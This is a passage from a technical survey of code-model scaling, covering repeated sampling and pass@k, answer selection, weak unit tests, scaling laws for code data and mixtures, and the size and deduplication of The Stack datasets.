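The gamma function Γ(r) depends on r but not on the number of attempts k, so the failure rate follows a power law in k with exponent r. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts. A smaller r means more problems have success chances near zero, so the failure rate falls more slowly.

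Schaeffer and colleagues tested both parts of the explanation on mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of open research models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, and the chances of success clustered near zero in the way the explanation requires. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the chances cluster this way. If a test set has no problems that a model almost always fails, the model's average result should therefore improve faster than a power law.

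Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had earlier derived the same law for one family of distributions and found that exponents of about 0.35 matched the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*. At that exponent, halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi also showed that the curves fit about as well under the assumption that attempts resemble one another, so that a hundred of them help less than a hundred independent ones would. But differences in difficulty between problems are the better explanation, because the attempts in those experiments were independent by design.

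Repeated attempts help only if the model already has some chance of solving the problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included less code. If so, repeated attempts can't replace training on code, though they can help a model that has had some solve many more problems.

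Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar counted 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems resolved, though some of those issues may have faulty tests.

### Choosing which answer to submit

Generating a thousand attempts helps little without a way to tell which are correct. The overall chance of success is pass@k multiplied by the chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one.

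Chen and colleagues tested this second factor on APPS, whose problems ask for whole programs and come in three tiers of difficulty. Each problem description includes three example inputs with their correct outputs. Codex wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers discarded those that failed any of the three examples, then picked one of the rest.

| APPS tier | One attempt | Any of 1,000 attempts | One answer chosen with the three examples |
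|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Choosing programs by testing them on the three examples that any contestant can see thus gave most of the benefit of perfect selection. Success rates on the harder tiers stayed low with either method, partly because some programs were too slow. On the interview problems, the success rate with 1,000 attempts would have been 7.9% if programs that gave no wrong answers but ran out of time had counted.

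DeepMind built AlphaCode around sampling and selection (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It trained the system on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and then on about 13,000 contest problems. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each new problem but could submit only ten. To keep the programs varied, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, with random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

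AlphaCode ran the programs on the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote more test inputs. Nobody had the correct outputs for these, but two programs that gave the same outputs on all of them were probably the same solution written in different ways. AlphaCode grouped the programs by their outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. This probably works because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

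On problems kept out of training, the best version solved 21.0% with a thousand programs per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase added between two and six percentage points. Selection was essential, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten random picks from a thousand. Li and colleagues found that perfect selection from the same programs would have solved many more problems.

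One of their side experiments shows how training data and attempts trade off. They pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on different data, then fine-tuned them all the same way on contest problems. With a thousand programs per problem, the version pretrained on GitHub code solved 12.4%, and the version pretrained mostly on ordinary text, with some GitHub code, solved 9.7%. With a hundred thousand, they solved 21.5% and 21.2%, so more attempts almost erased the advantage of more code. A version with no pretraining solved only 10.5% with that many attempts.

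Most questions outside programming come without tests. Two substitutes are a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, and a second model that scores the answers. Brown and colleagues tried both, and a combination of them, on answers to MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best method selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting inevitably stalls like this because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common one.

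Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics questions. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight models accepted the wrong answer. On these questions, nine judgements per answer were no better than one. On hard science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine judgements raised the success rate by up to five percentage points.

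### When tests accept wrong programs

One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Repeated sampling makes such gaps more costly. Suppose that a single attempt is correct with probability p, that correct programs always pass, and that a wrong program passes with probability f. Then

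share of passing programs that are correct = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If f is 5%, 99% of passing programs are correct when p is 0.9, 80% when p is 0.17, and only 9% when p is 0.005. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they do not raise these percentages. With weak tests, the true success rate therefore levels off below 100% even with unlimited attempts.

Li and colleagues measured the problem by hand. From each of several test sets, they took 50 problems that an AlphaCode model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem. On HumanEval, 30% of the programs were wrong, and on APPS, 60% were. On their own contest problems, the figure fell from 62% to 4% after they generated extra tests, bringing the average to about 200 per problem, and dropped problems with too few tests.

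Weak tests probably inflate Codex's score for a hundred attempts more than its score for one, because a program that passes the tests is most likely to be wrong on problems that need many attempts. Subtracting 30% from Codex's scores would be a mistake, though, because that figure comes from a different model, and a problem with one wrong program that passes the tests may also have correct ones.

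Weak tests also distort comparisons between models, in two ways that seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program is more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass if it came from a stronger model. On HumanEval, 1.5% of wrong programs passed for the weakest of 17 models and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are subtler and tests miss more of them. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With those pass rates, the formula above implies that 97% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

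A weak model therefore sometimes cannot catch up with a stronger one by sampling. If GPT-4o's first attempts are correct more often than the weaker model's programs that pass the tests, no number of attempts will close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in that position. They also found that when accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. The harm could be greater still in security work, where a hidden bug can give an attacker a way in.

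Tests can also reject correct solutions. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues have tests that give different results when run twice on the same solution. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing those issues. Of 122 contest problems they used, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. With such tests, extra attempts are partly just more chances for a program to happen to produce the particular output that the tests expect.

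### Whether pass@k measures skill

Success in one of a hundred attempts could be luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to "stumble onto a correct solution" and blurs the differences between models. It recommends values of k between 2 and 32. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds that rankings based on pass@k become unstable when k is close to the number of attempts drawn.

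Luck explains little of a model's success at programming, because almost no random string of characters is a working program, let alone one that solves the given problem. Repeated guessing was not enough for GPT-3, which stayed near zero on HumanEval with a hundred attempts, or for Pythia, which stayed at zero on contest problems with ten thousand.

The objection is more serious where answers are short. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so guesses could account for much of the rise. To check for guessing, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to school mathematics questions, and judged over 90% of it sound. On the questions that the model rarely got right, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases,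 and three of the other four came from a question with a wrong answer key. This is good evidence that Llama-3 was mostly not guessing, but a model as weak as the small Pythia may still have been.

A second objection is that pass@k assumes perfect selection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing pass@k as the score of a system with an oracle that knows the unit tests. The assumption is a flaw for someone who wants a single code suggestion and has no tests, so pass@1 is the right measure for them. But someone with a reliable checker can get close to pass@k, as the APPS results show. Attackers often have such a checker, since they can usually see whether a break-in has worked, and so do developers doing reinforcement learning on tests.

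### One long attempt or many short ones

Codex and AlphaCode wrote each program in one pass, without running or revising it. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and many can run code as they work. A single attempt may contain several drafts and the tests they failed.

OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), using the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points. o1-ioi was a reasoning model with a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's, while o3 was a later model with more reinforcement learning and no such procedure.

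| System | Programs written | Submissions per problem | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | clustering and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | none | 362 |
| o3 | 1,024 per problem | 50 | most computation used | 396 |

Choosing submissions by clustering and ranking gained o1-ioi 57 points over choosing at random. Its programs included enough good ones for a gold medal, but it could not find them within 50 submissions. More training helped more than better selection. o3 learned for itself part of what engineers had built by hand around o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two.

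o3 still wrote over a thousand programs per problem and submitted 50, so the result does not show that one long attempt has replaced many short ones, although it is sometimes read that way. Large-scale sampling has also remained useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used mass sampling, clustering and ranking to reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model.

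For ordinary use, it matters more whether a second or third attempt helps a current reasoning model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models 100 problems from AtCoder, a contest site. Each model wrote two programs per problem, and the one that passed more of the public examples counted as its answer. Compared with a single attempt, this added 31 correct answers across the five models and lost none. GLM-5 rose from 66% to 81% and GPT-OSS-120B from 91% to 97%. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and generally more expensive model, scored 93% with one attempt.

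When the model had to choose among three attempts, it scored an average of 8.6 points lower than with one attempt. The main reason was that the selection step often returned no usable choice, which counted as a failure. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the public examples to choose still worked much better. From the same sets of three programs, this method yielded 453 correct answers out of a possible 500, compared with 376 when the models chose.

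The same experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99% of the problems with one attempt, at about a cent each, so a second attempt could add almost nothing. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports a similar result on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line. Three runs of the open-weight Kimi K2.6 gained 4.8 points over one run and cost about $92, while a single run of a better proprietary model scored higher for $65. Three Kimi runs became competitive only after the researchers cut the cost of each run by shortening the record the model carried along.

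On longer tasks, neither making more attempts nor making each attempt longer reliably improves results. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more parallel attempts, so the extra computation should go into individual answers. But Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) that longer attempts can also stall. They ran the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B on 12 automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up code or writing formal proofs. On the task where they varied the working time, doubling it from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

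Independent attempts also levelled off, with 50 of them achieving at least 81% of the gain from 100. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. By this formula, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations.

Letting attempts learn from one another worked better. Wang and colleagues split a hundred copies of the model into ten teams of ten, and the copies in each team shared notes. The best team beat the best of a hundred independent copies on 10 of the 12 tasks. Good ideas spread within each team, while the separate teams kept exploring different approaches.

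The formula also explains why repeated attempts help the strongest models less. GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, scored high on these tasks, but its scores varied little from run to run. Because its σ is small, even many more runs add little to its best result.

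## Whether more code keeps reducing a model's errors

The Codex experiments varied model size but not the amount of training code. Researchers measure the effect of more code by training many models on different amounts of it and comparing their losses.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla rule

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. The most widely used form comes from a DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022):

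L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

For ordinary text, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Most of that is the floor, E, and the limited data adds about twice as much loss as the limited size.

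On a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets and found that an intermediate size gave the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of data rose at about the same rate, which is the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Earlier work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended that, for a computing budget ten times larger, the model should be more than five times larger but the data less than doubled. Chinchilla, the model trained to test the new rule, used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of The Pile. On the GitHub part its loss was 11% lower, although code made up only 4% of its training data.

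The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration against real training runs rather than a result that follows directly from the fitted coefficients, which imply about 60 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. The rule also minimises loss for a given training budget without accounting for running costs, so it does not apply to developers who overtrain small models to reduce those costs.

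### A scaling law for code

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to models trained only on code. They trained 117 models, one for each combination of nine model sizes and thirteen amounts of data. They report sizes from 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, though the paper's full list of runs stops at 3.18 billion, and between 2 and 128 billion tokens of data. All the models share one architecture, and they set the learning rate and batch size for each run by a published rule, so that differences in loss would come from size and data.

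The training code came from public GitHub repositories up to November 2023, already deduplicated and filtered by others. Luo and colleagues removed generated code and kept only a twentieth of the HTML and half of the Java, which left 896 billion tokens. They measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens of a company's private production code. The models were unlikely to have seen this code because it had never been public, and Luo and colleagues also checked for near-duplicates.

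Loss fell smoothly along both sides of the grid. For any amount of data, a larger model did better, and for any model size, more data did better. The fitted formula is

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

The table shows the calculation for a model with 2.27 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens, then with ten times as many parameters, ten times as many tokens, or both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite data | Predicted loss |
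|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2193 | 0.0154 | 0.0276 | 0.2623 |
| 2.27 billion | 3.41 trillion | 0.2193 | 0.0154 | 0.0139 | 0.2486 |
| 22.7 billion | 341 billion | 0.2193 | 0.0050 | 0.0276 | 0.2519 |
| 22.7 billion | 3.41 trillion | 0.2193 | 0.0050 | 0.0139 | 0.2382 |

Ten times as much data halves only the last term, because 10^−0.2983 is almost one half, so the total falls by about 5%. Halving that term again would take another tenfold increase, to 34 trillion tokens. More code therefore keeps helping, as the more-code view requires, but each halving takes ten times as much code as the one before.

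How much room for improvement remains depends heavily on the floor, which makes up more than four fifths of the predicted loss. Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer:

L = exp(−0.0047 × N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936 × N^−0.0614 − 14.0414) × D^(−k), where k = exp(−0.0209 × N^0.1943 − 0.1826)

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. It shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so the loss has no fixed floor. The exponent on the data, k, also depends on model size. At 2.27 billion parameters, the first term is about 0.196 and k is about 0.21. At that size, ten times as much data lowers the loss by about 0.021, compared with 0.014 under the simpler formula.

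Farseer matched the 117 results slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. It predicts a loss of less than one millionth with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Luo and colleagues defend this prediction on the grounds that almost every stretch of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite dataset, so the next token is fully determined. But that describes how well a model could memorise its training data. On new code some uncertainty must remain, because two good programmers will choose different names for the same variable. A floor of zero is therefore implausible, though the true floor could be well below 0.2193. The lowest loss the researchers report is 0.2538, which is too far above both proposed floors to distinguish between them.

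### One budget spent in three ways

Luo and colleagues then tested their formulas on three new models, each trained with about 5.4 × 10^21 operations. One followed the Chinchilla rule for text, another had the ratio of data to model size that Farseer predicted would be best for code, and the third had far more data for its size.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Chinchilla-form prediction |
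|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.2657 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.2623 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 0.2629 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, and Farseer predicted that loss to within 0.12%. But following the rule for text instead of the predicted best ratio raised the loss by only 1.2%, and using 424 tokens per parameter raised it by only 1.9%. With one run at each ratio, it is hard to say how much of these differences is due to chance.

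Both formulas got the order partly wrong, predicting that the model with 424 tokens per parameter would beat the one with 20, when it did slightly worse. They seem to overstate how much data can make up for a small model. A parabola through the three measured points, plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, reaches its minimum near 80 tokens per parameter. Three points are too few to locate the minimum precisely, but the experiment supports a best ratio several times higher than 20 more than it supports 150 in particular.

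The curve is so flat that the smallest of the three models has a loss only 0.7% higher than the largest. It has about a fifth of the parameters, so it would be much cheaper to run, and a company with plenty of code and many users would probably choose it.

### Why code may need more data

Luo and colleagues call code "data-hungry" because its best ratio was higher than the one for text at every budget they considered, and the gap widened as budgets grew. The widening follows from the exponents. When a budget is split in the best way, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

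α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With a fixed budget C = 6 × N × D, the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore grows as C^((α − β)/(α + β)). In the formula for code, the error due to finite size shrinks much faster than the error due to finite data, so most of any extra computation should go to data. The best ratio rises about 1.7-fold for every tenfold increase in the budget, compared with about 1.2-fold in the fitted formula for text.

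Their explanation is that code is repetitive. A model learns the syntax and common patterns early, and after that most new files contain little that is new to it. It has to train on a great deal more code to encounter a new kind of application. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The high ratios of existing code models, which prompted the study, are weak support because developers also train small models for a long time to give programmers code suggestions without delay.

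Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained general models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters and measured the best way to split compute between model size and training data, separately for programming tasks and factual questions. Programming tasks did best with a smaller model and more data than general text did, while factual questions did best with a larger model. The difference remained when code and factual text made up equal shares of the training data. They suggest that a model can compress the regularities of code but needs parameters to store facts.

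The same experiments are a reason not to treat any ratio of data to model size as fixed. As Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code, the best model size for programming increased. On their smallest budget, the best size also shifted by more than 30% depending on which held-out text they used to measure the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier trained models on GitHub code at four budgets and found that the best model size should grow slightly faster than the data. Luo and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in test data and filtering could explain the disagreement, but neither paper settles it.

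Luo and colleagues find that code models need more data, but they recommend prioritizing better data over more data, for instance by giving complex programs more weight. If most new code repeats what the model has already learned, collecting more is an inefficient way to find the useful remainder. Codex-S gained almost nine points from a small set of tested problems, which suggests what selection might achieve.

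*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, measured the value of selecting general training text. The researchers ranked documents by their similarity to practice questions from standard tests and trained over 500 models on the results. Matching the performance they got from this selection took about 2.1 times as much computation with a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times as much with no filter. The best share of the text to keep rose with the amount of computation, from the top 3% at 10^20 operations to the top 30% at 10^23. If code behaves the same way, selection cannot replace quantity for long, because larger models need more of the available code.

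Repeated code is also a poor substitute for new code. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws of the Chinchilla form assume a model sees each token once. Developers, however, often go through their data several times. In the earlier experiments on repeated text, up to four passes did little harm, but repetition may do more harm with code. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), replacing fresh code with repeated code, with the total held fixed, noticeably raised the loss on code.

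### Mixing code with ordinary text

Ordinary text is far more plentiful than code, so it would help if text could make up for a shortage of code. Luo and colleagues repeated their grid of 117 runs twice, once with 70% code and 30% text and once with 30% code and 70% text. They evaluated these 234 runs on the same measure, loss on private production code.

Including some text in the training data helped small models trained on little code. At 31.6 million parameters, the mixture with 70% code had a lower loss than pure code until the model had trained on almost 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 173 million the advantage had nearly disappeared, and at 940 million pure code had the lower loss at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. The researchers suggest that text helps a small model with little code to learn robust patterns, but hinders a larger one.

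The result against text is stronger than it looks, because the comparison counts only code tokens. A model trained on the 70% mixture got all the code that the pure-code model did, plus almost half as much again in text, and still did worse at the larger sizes. The advantage for text at 31.6 million parameters is weaker evidence, because it comes from extending the fitted curve below the smallest model in the experiments, which had about 200 million.

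These results don't show that developers should train only on code. The test measured how well a model predicts production code, not how well it understands a request in English. The test also treated all text alike. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and known training mixtures, scoring each by how well it predicted the correct answers to HumanEval. The total number of training tokens explained 41% of the variation in scores, while a formula that also included the mixture explained 92%.

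Adding data reduced the loss more when the training mixture included code. With a full mixture, the exponent on data was 0.45, so ten times the data cut the reducible part of the loss by about 65%. Without code, the exponent was 0.18, and the same increase cut it by only 34%. Mathematical text was even more strongly associated with good scores than code was, while books and encyclopedias were associated with worse scores. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that these are associations across models built by different teams. However, when they trained some new models on mixtures that their formula rated good or bad, the formula ranked the models correctly.

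### Differences between programming languages

The formula from Luo and colleagues treats all programming languages alike. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted a separate law for each of seven languages. For each language, they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 runs. In all seven languages, increasing the amount of data reduced the loss more than increasing the size of the model.

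Python gained the most from scale and Rust the least. Python also had the highest error floor and C# the lowest, with Java and Rust just above it. The researchers attribute these differences to how strict each language is. C# and Rust make programmers declare types and follow rigid rules, so the next token is easier to predict, while Python leaves more to personal style. A Rust model therefore learns most of what it can from fewer tokens.

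One experiment started with 64 billion tokens of code in one language and compared training on them twice with adding 64 billion tokens of another language. Adding another language generally gave a lower loss for six of the seven languages, but usually a slightly higher one for Python. The sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the paper's text gives a loss of 0.903 for Java alone and its table gives 0.794. If the general direction is right, code in other languages can partly make up for a shortage in one.

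Yang and colleagues also trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code each. The first model's training data was split equally among all seven languages. The second's had more of the languages that were most useful according to the scaling laws, such as Python, and less of those whose gains levelled off early. The second model scored higher on average, with no serious loss in any language, so developers can get part of the benefit of more code by changing the mix of languages in the same amount.

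### From lower loss to more solved problems

A lower loss is useful only if it leads to better programs. A small drop in loss could matter more than it appears to, because the loss is an average per token and a program must get many tokens right. If the loss on each token falls by 0.01, the probability of writing one particular 200-token program rises by a factor of e^2, or about seven. The effect on solving a problem is less direct, since a problem has many correct solutions and some tokens, such as those in comments, don't affect whether a program works.

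Researchers have measured how loss relates to coding test scores by comparing existing models. They usually convert the loss to bits per character, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that scores on each of several coding tests fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with correlations between −0.9 and −1.

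Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* that this line did not hold for newer models. They measured the loss of open code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data had been collected. Their tests covered writing, repairing and explaining code, and predicting what it does, in several languages. Before testing, they briefly trained every model on about 5,000 examples to teach it the expected answer format, because some models had lost points by returning no usable answer. This training cut one model's empty answers on a single test from 136 to one.

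The logarithm of the combined score then followed a straight line when plotted against loss, with a correlation of −0.956 and about half the error of a line through the raw scores. Each equal drop in loss therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, which adds more points when the model is already good. This pattern must eventually break down because no score can exceed 100%. Over a wider range, one would expect an S-shaped curve like the one Codex's pass rates followed.

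The fit was much worse for single tests than for the combined score, and worse for SQL, a database language, than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues accept that the fit is not accurate enough to predict the result of a given test. The comparison is good evidence that loss and ability usually improve together within a broad set of tasks, but it does not prove that lowering the loss causes better programming, since a team that collects better code may also do many other things well.

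The languages a model predicts best aren't always the ones it programs best in, as Cassano and colleagues found. Java had one of the lowest error floors in the later scaling laws from Yang and colleagues, but their 7-billion-parameter model solved only 15% of Java problems at the first attempt, against 34% in Python. A language can be easy to predict because it makes programmers write a lot of routine text.

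Yang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a trillion tokens, 90% of them code. Larger models solved more problems in every language. Averaged over five languages, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 9.8% with 0.5 billion parameters to 17.0% with 1.5 billion, 21.6% with 3 billion and 32.5% with 7 billion.

Successive open models also suggest, though less clearly, that more code raises pass rates. The share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt rose from 11.6% for GPT-J to 33.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which was trained on roughly 500 billion tokens of code. A model of the same size from Yang and colleagues was trained on about 900 billion tokens of code but solved only 34.2%. However, its code was divided among seven languages, and the three teams also differed in their filtering, architecture and total training. Despite these differences, the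 rise from GPT-J to Code Llama is large enough to count as evidence that more code helps, but the similar scores of the two later models are only weak evidence that it had stopped helping.

### From small models to the largest

The test at fixed computation was only about twice as large as the largest run in the grid, so it barely showed whether the formulas extend to bigger models. Current models use far more computation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 35 billion of them for each token. According to its model card, quoted by the news site The Stack, it was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The software company Arize puts the share of code in the final mixture at 54.6%, or about 16 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes over a thousand times as much computation as the test did.

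The two formulas differ by about 3% near the experiments, but by much more at that distance. For 35 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens of code, the Chinchilla form predicts a loss of 0.232 and Farseer predicts 0.191. For a trillion parameters and the same amount of code, they predict 0.229 and 0.075, a threefold difference. It is also unclear which parameter count applies to models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because Luo and colleagues studied only models that use all of them.

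Estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters also differ. For a tenfold increase in computation, the formula from Luo and colleagues implies 1.7 times as many tokens per parameter, while the GitHub experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues implies about 0.9 times as many. The combined formula that Yang and colleagues fitted for seven languages implies only 0.3 times as many, although they too describe code as favouring data. Even for ordinary text, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best number of tokens for a trillion-parameter model at 21 trillion by one method and 94 trillion by another. They also noticed that very small models gave a different trend from larger ones.

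Some of these problems come from how researchers choose their runs. If every model in a study has the same number of tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and researchers cannot tell which of them lowered the loss, whatever formula they fit. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 tiny models on English text to measure how much this harms predictions. Laws fitted to more varied runs predicted new results better in 97% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs they checked, 13 had too little variety. Both code studies should avoid this fault, since their tokens-per-parameter ratios run from below 1 to over 600. But varied runs still cannot show which formula is right outside the range of the experiments.

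The evidence that more code lowers a model's loss is much stronger than the evidence on how much. In the grid from Luo and colleagues, loss on code fell steadily over a 64-fold range of data with no sign of levelling off, and it kept falling in the larger test. A sudden stop just beyond that range would be surprising. But for the largest models, another tenfold increase in code could lower the loss by a few percent or by almost nothing. The leading companies' own loss records are better evidence of the size of that reduction than any formula fitted to models with 3 billion parameters.

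## How much code there is to train on

The best public measure of the supply of training code is The Stack, an open dataset of source code from GitHub. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released the first two versions. Hugging Face released the third, *The Stack v3*, in 2026.

| | v1 (2022) | v2 (2024) | v3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
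| Files with accepted licences | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After removing near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, about 900 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |

The training set grew about 25-fold in four years. Most of the increase came from keeping more of the code already on GitHub.

The 900 billion tokens that BigCode's *The Stack v2* gives for v2 also include material such as documentation and discussions. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the source code alone at 775 billion. Even v3 is small next to the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for usable public text of all kinds.

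### From a crawl to a training set

For v3, Hugging Face listed every GitHub repository in either of two public records, then downloaded the latest version of each one's main branch. It included forks, copies of other people's repositories, only if at least five users had starred them. The crawl covered 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion files. Of these, 13.5 billion files were binary, larger than 5 megabytes or otherwise unsuitable, and another 14.8 billion were text in no recognisable language.

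Many of the remaining files are exact copies of one another, so the dataset stores each distinct file once. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the GitHub crawl for v1 contained 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were distinct.

Near-duplicates are harder to find, because changing a single space makes two files different. Hugging Face compares the sets of five-token runs that files contain, where a token is roughly a word or name. The similarity of two files is

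J = (number of runs in both files) / (number of runs in at least one of them)

Two files count as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, J, is 0.7 or more. A 100-token file has 96 five-token runs. If all of them are different, changing one token in the middle alters five, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs and J is 0.90. Three scattered changes lower J to 0.73 and four lower it to 0.66, so a copy with four changes counts as a separate file.

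Comparing billions of files pair by pair would take too long. A method called MinHash instead uses a random function to turn every run into a number and keeps each file's smallest number. The probability that two files have the same smallest number equals J. With 256 such functions, the share of matching numbers estimates J with a typical error of about 0.03. An index finds likely matches without checking every pair, and one file from each group of matches stays in the training set, usually the one from the repository with the most stars.

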